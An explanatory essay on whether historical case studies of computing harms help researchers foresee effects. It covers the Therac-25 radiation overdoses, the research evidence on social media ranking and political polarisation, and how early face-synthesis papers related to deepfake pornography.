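# Case studies of past harms from computing, and whether they help researchers foresee the effects of new work

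## What is a retrospective case study of harm, and what is it meant to do for a researcher?

A retrospective case study of harm is an account, written once the outcome is known, of how a technology hurt people and how people discovered the harm. Official inquiries into the Challenger space shuttle and the Three Mile Island reactor produced famous examples. Case studies in computing now cover much more than accidents. They include political hostility on social media, deepfakes (synthetic or altered recordings that convincingly show a real person doing or saying what they did not), and software that disabled people cannot use. Teachers present these histories to students, and some researchers have built tools for browsing them. They hope that people who know how earlier work went wrong will foresee problems in their own. Whether that hope is justified depends a good deal on what counts as foreseeing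 a problem.

### The Therac-25

One of the most widely cited cases in computing is the Therac-25, an accelerator that treated tumours with either an electron beam or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold the machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses of radiation to six patients in American and Canadian clinics. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

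X-ray treatment needs an electron current about a hundred times stronger than electron treatment does, because a filter in the beam's path absorbs so much of the output. A turntable moves the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam fires while the turntable is in the wrong position, the patient receives far too much radiation. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that block the beam when something is out of place) to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL gave most of that job to software and chose not to duplicate all the old hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the chance of "Computer selects wrong energy" at one in a hundred billion and gave no source for the number.

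A typical single dose at the time was about 200 rads (the rad was then the unit for absorbed radiation). The hospital's physicist later estimated that the first victim, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. She lost a breast and the use of her arm. Two men died after overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986.

For ten months nobody understood what was causing the overdoses, and AECL repeatedly told clinics that an overdose was impossible. The explanation came from Tyler, where the same operator had treated both men. Both times she had typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and carried on. The machine then stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. In the first accident, the display showed that only 6 of the 202 requested units had been delivered.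 After the second, the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, shut the machine down and worked through the sequence with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. Eventually they could produce the message at will by typing fast. AECL's engineers had been unable to reproduce the fault until Hager told them about the speed.

The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program checked for edits only during the first part of that time. If an operator finished a correction within the eight seconds, it changed the screen and the turntable but not the beam settings. So the machine could fire a beam set for X-rays with the turntable in position for electrons. The sensors then saturated, so the display showed a low dose.

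Leveson and Turner argue, with good evidence, that the problem was the machine's design and not just the Tyler bug. A different bug in another part of the code caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The Therac-20 also contained the Tyler bug. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 kept blowing fuses whenever a new class of students arrived, and traced the failures to their erratic editing, but nobody had been harmed because the hardware would not let the beam turn on. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe.

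Few case studies offer a comparison as good as that one, which shows the same fault with and without the safeguard. Even in this case, Leveson and Turner could not see AECL's internal development records and learned nothing about the background of the one programmer who wrote the code. Nobody can say which errors caused the first three overdoses.

### Unanticipated, unintended, undesirable

Whether AECL foresaw the overdoses is a separate question from whether it wanted them. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about foresight in a 1936 paper, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", and named several things that stop people from anticipating what their actions will do. They may lack the knowledge. They may make an error, for instance by assuming that what worked before will work in a new situation. AECL's reuse of old software on a machine without the old interlocks fits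 this fairly well. Or they may care so much about the immediate result that they consider no other, which Merton called "the imperious immediacy of interest".

Later writers mostly replaced his word, "unanticipated", with "unintended", which means something different. An *unanticipated* consequence is an effect that the people responsible did not foresee. An *unintended* consequence is one they did not aim at, though they may have foreseen it. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) point out in *That's important, but* that every unanticipated consequence is also unintended, but not the reverse. An *undesirable* consequence is a negative effect on people or society, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) prefer this term in *BLIP* because it keeps attention on the harm, and it is the safest of the three when nobody knows who expected what.

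The difference matters for blame. In *Unintended by Design*, Parvin and Pollock (2020) describe a coffee-shop conversation, a composite of several they have had. An enthusiast for "smart cities" praises a central traffic system that could clear the road for ambulances. His colleague raises mass surveillance, the risk that one hack could spread across the whole city, and the environmental cost of the sensors. She adds that patients might reach the hospital sooner only to wait in the same queue. He replies, "Sure. There are always unintended consequences," and the conversation ends there.

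But he can hardly claim ignorance, since she has just told him. Parvin and Pollock object that "unintended" suggests "unforeseeable", and so lets people acknowledge a harm while disowning it. They accept that outsiders cannot know what a designer intended, but outsiders can dispute the claim that nobody could have anticipated the result. Their reasoning seems right, though a composite anecdote can show only that the word can be used this way, not how often it is.

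It also helps to ask who anticipated the harm. After the Marietta accident in June 1985, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, telephoned AECL to ask whether the Therac-25 could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out first. Three days later, the company's engineers told him that it could not. By November, a consultant and Canada's radiation regulator had both called for a check on the turntable that did not depend on the computer. AECL never intended the overdoses, but each of these messages made it less accurate to say that the company had not anticipated them. The overdoses in Tyler were still unanticipated for the patients and operators there, who had not heard about any of these messages.

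Scholars are often imprecise about unintended consequences. Benbya, Strich and Trieu (2025), in *Accounting for Unintended Consequences in IS Research*, searched the leading information systems journals and found only 15 papers that were mainly about unintended consequences. Many of the studies they reviewed didn't clearly define the term, and questions such as "unintended by whom" often went unanswered. Researchers in the field typically studied these effects only after they had appeared in practice.

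### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* gives a structural reason for studying harms late. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, businesses, habits and other systems have grown up around it, and change has become expensive and slow. His summary begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018).

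The Therac-25 is a small example of this. Keeping the interlocks in the original design would have cost some money, but putting safeguards back into eleven installed machines took five revisions of a corrective plan and wasn't finished until more than two years after the Tyler accidents.

Past cases seem to offer a way around the first half of the dilemma. Researchers cannot study the effects of a technology that does not exist yet, but they may be able to learn about them early from an older technology that had similar effects. Collingridge's account allows for this. Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that, for him, the knowledge needed to avoid "big mistakes" may concern a class of similar decisions, even while the particular technology remains poorly understood.

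A UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, gives a reason to think past cases can help researchers foresee harm. A new technology does not have to bring a new kind of risk. A novel factory process still burns fuel and leaves waste, and chemists know what those do. The article argues that most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over forty years involved familiar mechanisms, whether the technology was old or new. Control has gone badly, it argues, where the causal mechanism is new, where the risk depends on how people and institutions respond, and where the technology is a diffuse capability with no clear boundary. A radiation overdose is one of the easier risks to control, since doctors knew what radiation does to tissue. Many of the harms that computing researchers now worry about look more like political hostility on social media, which is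 one of the harder ones.

Collingridge's advice, as Genus and Stirling describe it, was to keep options open, make systems tolerate error, and prefer reversible choices, rather than rely mainly on prediction. An interlock is a modest example, since it protects patients from bugs that nobody has thought of.

Doubts about relying on history are not new. A US National Academies panel considered building *Existing Processes of Assessment and Decision*, its report on how society judges new technologies, around historical case studies. It dropped the idea, writing that "Hindsight alone plainly will not suffice". Yet people who assess technologies for a living can hardly avoid using the past. *Eclectic, random, intuitive?* (2017) describes their knowledge of the future as resting substantially on past developments and the similarities between those and the present. It adds that scholars have paid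 little attention to how these assessors use history.

### Narratives, catalogues and old predictions

Historical material comes in different forms, and the form affects what researchers can learn from it. Leveson and Turner's study is a single long narrative. It describes a mechanism in enough detail for a reader to ask whether the same mechanism is present elsewhere, but it covers only one machine.

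A catalogue, by contrast, covers many cases briefly and groups them under headings. One example is Blip, a website on which Pang and colleagues collect thousands of summaries of harms from online articles. A reader can get through many cases in fifteen minutes, but will more often learn that something happened than why it happened.

Other historians begin with what people at the time expected and then check it against events. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) does this for Americans' predictions about new technologies and their effects. This kind of material is the least vivid and probably the least used in teaching, but it includes failed predictions, which a narrative that starts from a disaster tends to leave out. Tim Still's telephone call stands out because of what happened next, but nobody has recorded how many worried physicists rang manufacturers about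 machines that turned out to be fine.

### Breadth, accuracy and action

Suppose a researcher studies such cases and gets better at foresight. That could mean at least three things.

*Breadth* means naming more kinds of harm. Researchers who used Blip listed more undesirable consequences than they had from memory and web searches. *Accuracy* means predicting more correctly. Wise's study measured this and found that fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specific expertise made no difference, and predictions about the effects of technologies were less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. *Action* means changing the work. In 1987, AECL finally agreed to fit the Therac-25 with a turntable sensor and a hardware shutdown that did not rely on the software.

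A longer list of possible harms is not necessarily a more accurate forecast. Someone who names every conceivable harm will have named the real one without predicting anything useful. Accuracy in one kind of forecast also does not guarantee accuracy in another. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* revisits a hundred forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967. About 80% of those on computers and communication proved correct, compared with half or less in every other field. But these were forecasts of which innovations would arrive, and Wise's results suggest that the people who got them right could still have done poorly at predicting what computers would do to society.

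An accurate prediction does not necessarily lead to action either. Still's suspicion was very specific and, as far as anyone can now tell, correct, but it changed nothing because he had no authority over the design and the people who did told him he was wrong. AECL likewise declined to fit the independent turntable check when the regulator asked for it. Computing researchers may not act even when they can. Do and colleagues interviewed 20, who generally thought it important to anticipate the effects of their work but rarely made this part of their research.

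People can also act on a prediction that is wrong. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, but they redesigned the switch arrangement and announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". The real cause was probably in the software. When a patient in Yakima developed striped burns that December, the hospital's staff ruled out an overdose, partly because of that figure. Acting on the wrong prediction did additional damage because it gave people a reason to stop looking for the cause.

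Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reviewed the lessons of the Therac-25 study decades later and found most of them unheeded. Radiation overdoses of the same general type had continued. Designers were still replacing hardware safeguards with software, in aircraft and nuclear plants as well as in medicine, and companies were still trusting risk calculations that left out software flaws. This is one very experienced accident investigator's judgement, not a count, and it does not show how many accidents the study prevented. Still, Leveson's findings make it doubtful that engineers will apply a case's lessons just because the case is famous.

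## How did political polarisation come to be seen as a harm of social media, and does the evidence bear this out?

The Therac-25's overdoses are undisputed, but it is much harder to establish whether social media has made people more hostile to their political opponents, because American politics was growing more hostile before Facebook existed and nobody can rerun the past twenty years without it. Critics usually blame social media for *affective polarisation*, meaning dislike of people who support the opposing party. Researchers tend to measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which survey respondents rate the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A person's rating can fall without any change in their views on policy, and vice versa.

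### Predictions from before the platforms

In the mid-1990s, many people expected the internet to turn the world into a global village. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1996), in *Electronic Communities*, asked whether it might instead divide people into "cyberbalkans", groups that talk mostly among themselves. They had no social media platform to observe, so they built a mathematical model.

Each person in the model can keep up with only a few contacts. An index of how separate the communities are runs from 0, when everyone belongs to every community, to 1, when no two communities share a member. Without the internet, people choose their contacts from their neighbours, who are of different types. With it, people who prefer their own type can find them anywhere. In a revised version of the paper, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997) work through an example with twelve people of three types, in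 which moving from local to worldwide contact raises the index from 0.35 to 1. A weaker preference also raises the index, from 0.49 to 0.84, when people with worldwide access reserve only one of their two contacts for their own type and leave the other to chance.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson were clear that separation was not inevitable, because the same technology mixes people together if their tastes are more varied than their neighbourhoods. They did warn that like-minded people who found each other online could "further polarize their views", but their model describes who talks to whom and does not include hatred.

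In *Republic.com*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) worried about the "Daily Me", a personalised news service that would show people only the topics and opinions they already liked. His main evidence, in a passage republished as *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, came from experiments on *group polarisation*, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other. In one, French citizens became more critical of the United States after discussing it. Sunstein gives two explanations. A group that leans against gun control will hear many arguments against it and few in favour, so its members' views shift further the same way. People also want the group to think well of them, and adjust their opinions to fit.

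Sunstein thought that reading one-sided websites could have the same effect without any discussion. He predicted that enough people would shut out their opponents to be dangerous, though not that most would, and he pointed out that like-minded groups had also helped the antislavery and civil rights movements grow. In *Shaking Hands*, the sociologist Michael Schudson called Sunstein's concern "not misplaced" but "exaggerated". He replied that people still share a great deal of everyday life whatever they read.

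Hindsight bias can make these two works seem closer to forecasts of Facebook than they were. Their main concern was that users would wall themselves off by choice, and neither described a company ranking posts by how many angry comments they were likely to get.

### The filter bubble

In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser shifted the blame from users to software. In a talk transcribed by DigitalCast, he said that Facebook had dropped conservatives from his feed without asking him because he clicked more often on his liberal friends' links. He also told WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble* that he had two acquaintances search for "BP" during the company's oil spill, and that one saw news about the spill while the other saw stock tips. Pariser called the result a *filter bubble*, which he defined in an interview with The Marginalian (2011) as the "personal universe of information" that automatic filters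 build around each user.

One of Eli Pariser's fears was that feeds would lose unpleasant news. On Democracy Now!'s *Eli Pariser on the Filter Bubble*, he observed that people happily click "like" on a friend's marathon or cake but not on news of the war in Afghanistan. Within a decade, critics were complaining that feeds were full of political fury, which seems almost the opposite problem.

One man's feed and a pair of searches raised a suspicion but could not show how common filter bubbles were. Researchers outside Facebook had no good way to find out until the company gave some of them access to its data for the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that the median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, 14.7% from sources on the other side,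 and the rest from sources in between. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side. The researchers classified sources, not individual posts, so a recipe shared by a conservative friend counted as conservative content. Even so, most users were clearly not confined to their own side, and political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed.

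### What Facebook's staff reported

The accusation became much more serious when journalists obtained Facebook's internal documents. Horwitz and Seetharaman reported in the Wall Street Journal that the company had studied the problem and then largely shelved the research (*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, 2020). Lawsuits have since brought out other internal documents.

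In a 2016 presentation, Monica Lee, a Facebook sociologist, reported that more than a third of the large German political groups on the platform contained extremist content, and that Facebook's own recommendation tools led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups. The 64% figure concerns the tools that suggest groups, not the ranking of the news feed, and it does not show whether the people who joined became more hostile. The general worry was stated bluntly on a 2018 slide: "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness."

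One of the remedies staff proposed, called "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the influence of hyperactive accounts, which were much more partisan than average. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence over what others saw than someone who did so 15 times. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, objected that the change would be unfair to the platform's most dedicated users. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved it but cut its strength by 80%. Kaplan later explained his caution by saying that he had been vetting such proposals for, among other things, their potential unintended consequences. Parvin and Pollock complained about a different use of that phrase, which was to disown a harm.

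A year later, the Journal published more documents, this time about the feed. In 2018 Facebook had begun to promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Company records described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that it did so partly because research suggested that passively watching videos was bad for people, and partly because it was alarmed that users were commenting and sharing less.

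Within months, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the change was encouraging divisive posts. He cited BuzzFeed's own post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. In Poland, one political party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly but that "you use what works". In 2020, Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Facebook had already removed it for civic and health information, but Zuckerberg did not want to extend the removal to other posts if people would interact less as a result.

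These reports are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed and what its executives decided, but weaker evidence of the effect on politics. BuzzFeed was losing traffic, so it had a reason to complain. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their insults. Facebook answered that American divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, which is true but does not address whether the 2018 change made them worse.

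### How ranking could make people more hostile

In the proposed mechanism, a platform predicts how likely a user is to react to each post and puts the posts most likely to get a reaction near the top. The ranking therefore depends on how much each kind of reaction counts. Facebook evaluated its 2018 ranking change with a points system that gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, a holiday photograph with 1,000 likes would score 1,000, while an inflammatory post with 100 likes and 50 substantial comments would score 1,600, even if every comment was furious.

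If hostile posts provoke more comments, users will see more of those posts. Publishers and politicians then notice what does well and produce more of it. Readers who see many attacks on the other party, or by it, come to dislike its supporters more.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Feeds do promote posts that get reactions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared the two feeds on X (formerly Twitter), one ranked by the company's algorithm and one showing the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed also had far fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists.

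It is less clear that people react to posts because they are hostile. On X, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This fits poorly with the popular account, though it may not contradict Facebook's staff, who were looking at a different platform that gave heavy weight to comments. More direct evidence comes from Facebook, where Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some users a newest-first feed. Those users saw less uncivil content than they would have seen under Facebook's usual ranking, by almost half according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research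 Studies*.

There is little evidence for the next step, the change in what publishers and parties write, beyond the testimony that Facebook collected. Researchers have run experiments only on the last step, the effect on readers.

### The experiments

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Feelings towards the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest-first feed on Facebook and Instagram for three months in 2020 | No significant change |
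| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less content from like-minded sources on Facebook for three months in 2020 | No measurable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down or added on X for a week in 2024 | About two degrees warmer or colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked or newest-first feed on X for seven weeks in 2023 | No significant change |

The first two studies come from a collaboration between outside academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company. The academics had the final say over the analysis and took no money from Meta, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda", as Iyer reports.

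People given Guess and colleagues' newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. Those on Facebook saw less incivility, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The newest-first feed did not detectably change people's political attitudes. A companion experiment tested resharing, which Facebook's staff had blamed for spreading toxic posts. The researchers studied about 23,000 Facebook users and removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for three months (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023). This had no significant effect on polarisation either.

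Nyhan and colleagues went after the echo chamber. Among 23,377 users, they cut the share of content from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% for the treated group. None of their eight main measures of political attitudes moved measurably, and they could rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers typically vary.)

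Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the papers added to research finding "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The word "alone" makes that claim easy to defend, since hardly anyone thinks social media is the only cause. Cunningham (2023) more usefully criticised the whole discussion for asking whether the changes had "an effect", when the experiments could only rule out effects larger than, by his estimate, roughly 0.03 standard deviations. A smaller effect could still matter if it accumulated over years, and a three-month experiment would miss it.

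Piccardi and colleagues could alter the X feed without the company's permission because their participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as contempt for the other party's supporters or support for political violence. A political post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Of the 1,256 people who finished the study, 727 were in an experiment that pushed these posts far down the feed and 529 were in one that added more of them. Each experiment included a control group whose feed stayed the same. The study lasted ten days, but the first three were only for measuring what people normally saw and felt.

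People who saw fewer hostile posts later rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, and people who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these differences to about three years of the usual American trend. Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

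This is the best evidence that hostile posts can make people more hostile, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The plausible range for the first result is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The two effects were also oddly similar, given that the first experiment moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down people's feeds and the second added only about 11. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Participants reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

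Gauthier and colleagues tested X's real algorithm by randomly assigning users to the ranked feed or the newest-first feed, and 4,965 completed the study. Users who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans care about, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Views did not change among users who switched from the ranked feed to the newest-first one.

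Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Users who came across conservative activists in the ranked feed began following them. People who later leave the ranked feed still see the accounts they followed there, so switching the algorithm off does not undo its effects. However, only about a quarter of the participants had been using the newest-first feed, which they had to choose deliberately, and such people may respond differently for reasons the researchers could not measure.

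### How all of these results can be true

The Facebook experiments and Piccardi and colleagues' study probably got different results because the researchers changed different things. The Facebook experiments were not simply too small to detect the two-degree shift that Piccardi and colleagues found. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of around 20 degrees, that shift is about 0.1 standard deviations, and Nyhan and colleagues' estimate for affective polarisation was within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

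Nyhan and colleagues changed the political mix of sources in people's feeds, but uncivil content fell only from 3.15% of what people saw to 2.81%, a drop of a little over one post a day. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the hostile posts, which had made up more than a tenth of what their participants saw, and left the rest of the feed alone. They had chosen people whose feeds contained some politics, and ran the study in an election summer. Guess and colleagues' newest-first feed reduced incivility substantially but also increased political and untrustworthy content, and those changes may have had opposite effects on polarisation.

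The outcomes differ too. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues changed opinions about policy and current events, but not feelings about the other party. Their explanation for why switching off an algorithm has no effect could also be used to dismiss the Meta results, since Facebook may have already done its damage before 2020. That is quite possible for policy views. It is a weaker defence of the claim that ranking causes affective polarisation, because even switching the algorithm on did not increase affective polarisation on X.

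None of these experiments could test the Polish and Spanish parties' claim, because each one changed the feeds of some individuals while everyone else's stayed the same. If ranking has made politicians and publishers nastier, the treatment and control groups both live with nastier politics, and comparing them will not reveal the effect. To measure it, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole country, or at least for everyone in a large community, and see how people's posts change.

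Experiments in which people leave a platform come a little closer to measuring its full effect on them. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 study. But those people also gave up everything else on Facebook, so the result cannot be attributed to the feed's ranking.

### The long-term trend

In 2017, Boxell and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that polarisation in the United States had grown most among the demographic groups least likely to use the internet and social media. If social media were the main reason that Americans have come to dislike their political opponents, one would expect the dislike to have grown fastest among the people who use it most. Facebook publicised the finding. Its *Extremism is bad for our business* (2021) also cites research showing that polarisation had fallen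 in some countries while internet use rose.

Facebook has an obvious interest in the matter, but the objection is still serious, and it is hard to reconcile with any account in which social media was the main cause of polarisation. It does not rule out a smaller role, because the comparison is between groups, and something else could have been polarising older Americans, who use the internet less, even faster. Social media may also affect people who never go online, if it changes how politicians behave or what television covers. This is plausible but very difficult to test, so defenders of the popular account should not rely on it heavily.

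Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress in March 2021 that it was "not at all clear" from the research that social networks were polarising people (Brookings, *How tech platforms fuel U.S. political polarization*). Later that year, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reviewed the research in *Fueling the Fire* and concluded that the platforms were "not the main cause of rising partisan hatred" but did intensify it, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Experiments published since then fit well with the conclusion that platforms are not the main cause, but only partly support the conclusion that they intensify partisan hatred. Hostile posts made people on X colder towards the other party, but changes to the ranking as a whole did not.

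### Presenting the case to students

A teacher can accurately say that Facebook's staff warned that the 2018 ranking was encouraging angrier political posts, and that executives weakened or rejected several of the fixes staff proposed. A teacher can also say that Facebook's ranking showed people more uncivil content than a newest-first feed would have, and that seeing more hostile political posts for a week made X users slightly colder towards the other party.

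The claim that Facebook's algorithm polarised America goes well beyond the evidence. Polarisation was rising before Facebook existed, it rose most among the people who spent the least time online, and taking users off the algorithm for three months did not measurably reduce it. Most people are also not in filter bubbles, at least on Facebook.

These corrections matter for anyone who hopes to use the case to foresee problems in their own work. A student who learns that the harm came from echo chambers will probably suggest showing users more posts from the other side. Nyhan and colleagues tried something close to that, and it did not reduce hostility. Piccardi and colleagues got a better result by showing people fewer hostile posts.

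## How did deepfakes grow out of published research, and what had the researchers said about misuse?

Nobody seriously doubts the harm from deepfakes, unlike the harm from polarisation. The first deepfakes to attract wide attention, in late 2017, put famous women's faces into pornographic videos. Studies that have counted deepfakes since then have found mostly sexual images of women, made without their consent. It is less clear how much deepfakes owed to published research, and whether the researchers could have foreseen the harm. Their papers are still available, so anyone can check what they wrote about misuse at the time.

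### Three papers

Accounts of deepfakes often begin with *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced a method for generating images by training two neural networks against each other. A "generator" turns random noise into images, and a "discriminator" is trained to estimate the probability that an image is real rather than generated. The generator is trained to increase the discriminator's error rate. In the ideal case, the discriminator cannot distinguish generated images from real ones and gives every image a probability of one half. The method made it easier to produce sharp, realistic pictures, because nobody had to specify what makes a picture realistic.

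Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, but only to explain how the training works. They tested the method on handwritten digits, small faces and small photographs, and put their code online. The generated images were far from realistic enough to fool anyone about a real person. The researchers wrote nothing about misuse, and their suggestions for future work were all technical.

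Two years later, *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2016) came much closer. When a person makes faces at a webcam, someone in an existing YouTube video appears to make the same faces at the same moment. The software fits a three-dimensional model to both faces, copies the expression from one to the other, and redraws the face in the video. It fills in the inside of the mouth with a suitable image from elsewhere in the same person's footage. Earlier systems had been slow or had needed a camera that measures depth. Face2Face worked on ordinary video and ran at about 28 frames a second on a desktop computer.

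Thies and colleagues wanted to make their changes to faces in videos "virtually impossible to notice". They proposed using the system to dub films and to match a speaker's face to a translator's words in video calls. Their list of limitations includes hard shadows, beards and long hair, but not misuse, even though the videos they used included some of Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin.

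Others noticed the problem immediately. In March 2016, the online video news site Tubefilter (2016) predicted that Face2Face would help "trolls and con artists" fake soundbites from famous people. It also quoted one of the researchers, Matthias Niessner, as saying that the software was not publicly available. In an undated note on the project's web page, apparently written in response to such worries, Thies and colleagues defend the demonstration as pure research. They point out that films have contained convincing synthetic images for over 30 years, and add that they are also working on ways to detect edited video.

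Their public position later changed. In October 2018, at the European Commission's invitation, Nießner and Thies demonstrated Face2Face at a Brussels conference on protecting the 2019 European elections from interference (Nießner and Thies, 2018, *EU Commission*). By January 2019 the team was writing that the method, combined with a voice impersonator, could help people defame others or spread fake news. They called it a "game changer" because it let non-experts do what had once required specialists and a lot of time. This was already true in 2016, when they had presented the method purely as an achievement.

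Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017), in *Synthesizing Obama*, used a recording of Obama's voice to produce a video of him speaking the words, without needing an actor. They trained a neural network on 14 hours of his weekly addresses to learn how his mouth moves, then used software to blend a matching mouth into other footage of him. Most earlier attempts at photorealistic speech had required people to read set sentences in a laboratory. This method needed a lot of video, but it could use footage that was already online.

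The paper lists several benefits, including video calls that use less data and moving lips that deaf people could read during a phone call. It does not mention misuse. But the researchers had thought about it, because Steven Seitz discussed it in a press release from the University of Washington (2017) that month. "You can't just take anyone's voice and turn it into an Obama video," he said, explaining that the team had decided not to put other people's words into someone's mouth. According to the release, a reversed version of the system might detect fake videos.

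Seitz's reassurance was weaker than it sounded. Suwajanakorn and colleagues had tried their system on a voice impressionist and reported that the lip movements still looked reasonable, though somewhat worse. They also showed how to cut a speech down to selected passages and generate a seamless video of the result, which would be as useful for distorting a speech as for summarising it. For future work, they suggested a single network that could imitate anyone from a small sample of video.

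Computing conferences had not yet begun to ask for impact statements, so researchers who had thought about misuse had little reason to write about it. A paper's failure to mention misuse is therefore poor evidence that the researchers had not anticipated any. When Niessner's and Seitz's teams discussed misuse in public, they talked about fake videos deceiving people. None of the papers or statements described here mentions pornography.

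### From Reddit to free software

Timothy Anderson of Stanford says the Reddit forum for deepfakes began on 2 November 2017. It took its name from a user called "deepfakes", who was posting pornographic videos with the faces of actresses such as Gal Gadot. That December, Cole (2017) brought the videos to wide attention in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here*, written for the technology site Motherboard. The man behind the account told Motherboard that he was a programmer working from home, according to The Daily Dot. "I just found a clever way to do face-swap," he said.

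The Reddit user depended on published research in a general way, since he used machine-learning tools that researchers and companies had released for free. But the three papers did not lead directly to his videos. Face2Face changed the expression of the person in a video while keeping their identity, and it did not use neural networks to generate faces. Putting one person's face on another person's body is a different task, which other graphics researchers had worked on since at least 2011. Early deepfake programs mostly used autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to compress an image and rebuild it. The adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues had invented came into wider use for deepfakes only later. The papers show how quickly the field was moving towards convincing fakes on cheap equipment, but stopping any one of them would probably not have stopped the Reddit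 user.

Free software then let people make deepfakes without his skills. By mid-January 2018, members of the deepfakes forums had made a simple program called FakeApp, as VICE later recounted. Reddit banned the main forum within weeks, but people had already copied the code to GitHub, a site where programmers share and improve software. A year later, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), apps could "strip" the clothes off any woman in a photograph. People could use them without a video or any understanding of the software, and could target women who weren't famous.

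### The harm that people feared and the harm that came

Many commentators worried mainly about politics. They expected a forged video of a candidate to swing an election, or fakes to become so common that people stopped believing real footage. Hany Farid, an expert on detecting manipulated images, told Knowable Magazine that fake content was not new and that the danger came from the number of people who could now produce it.

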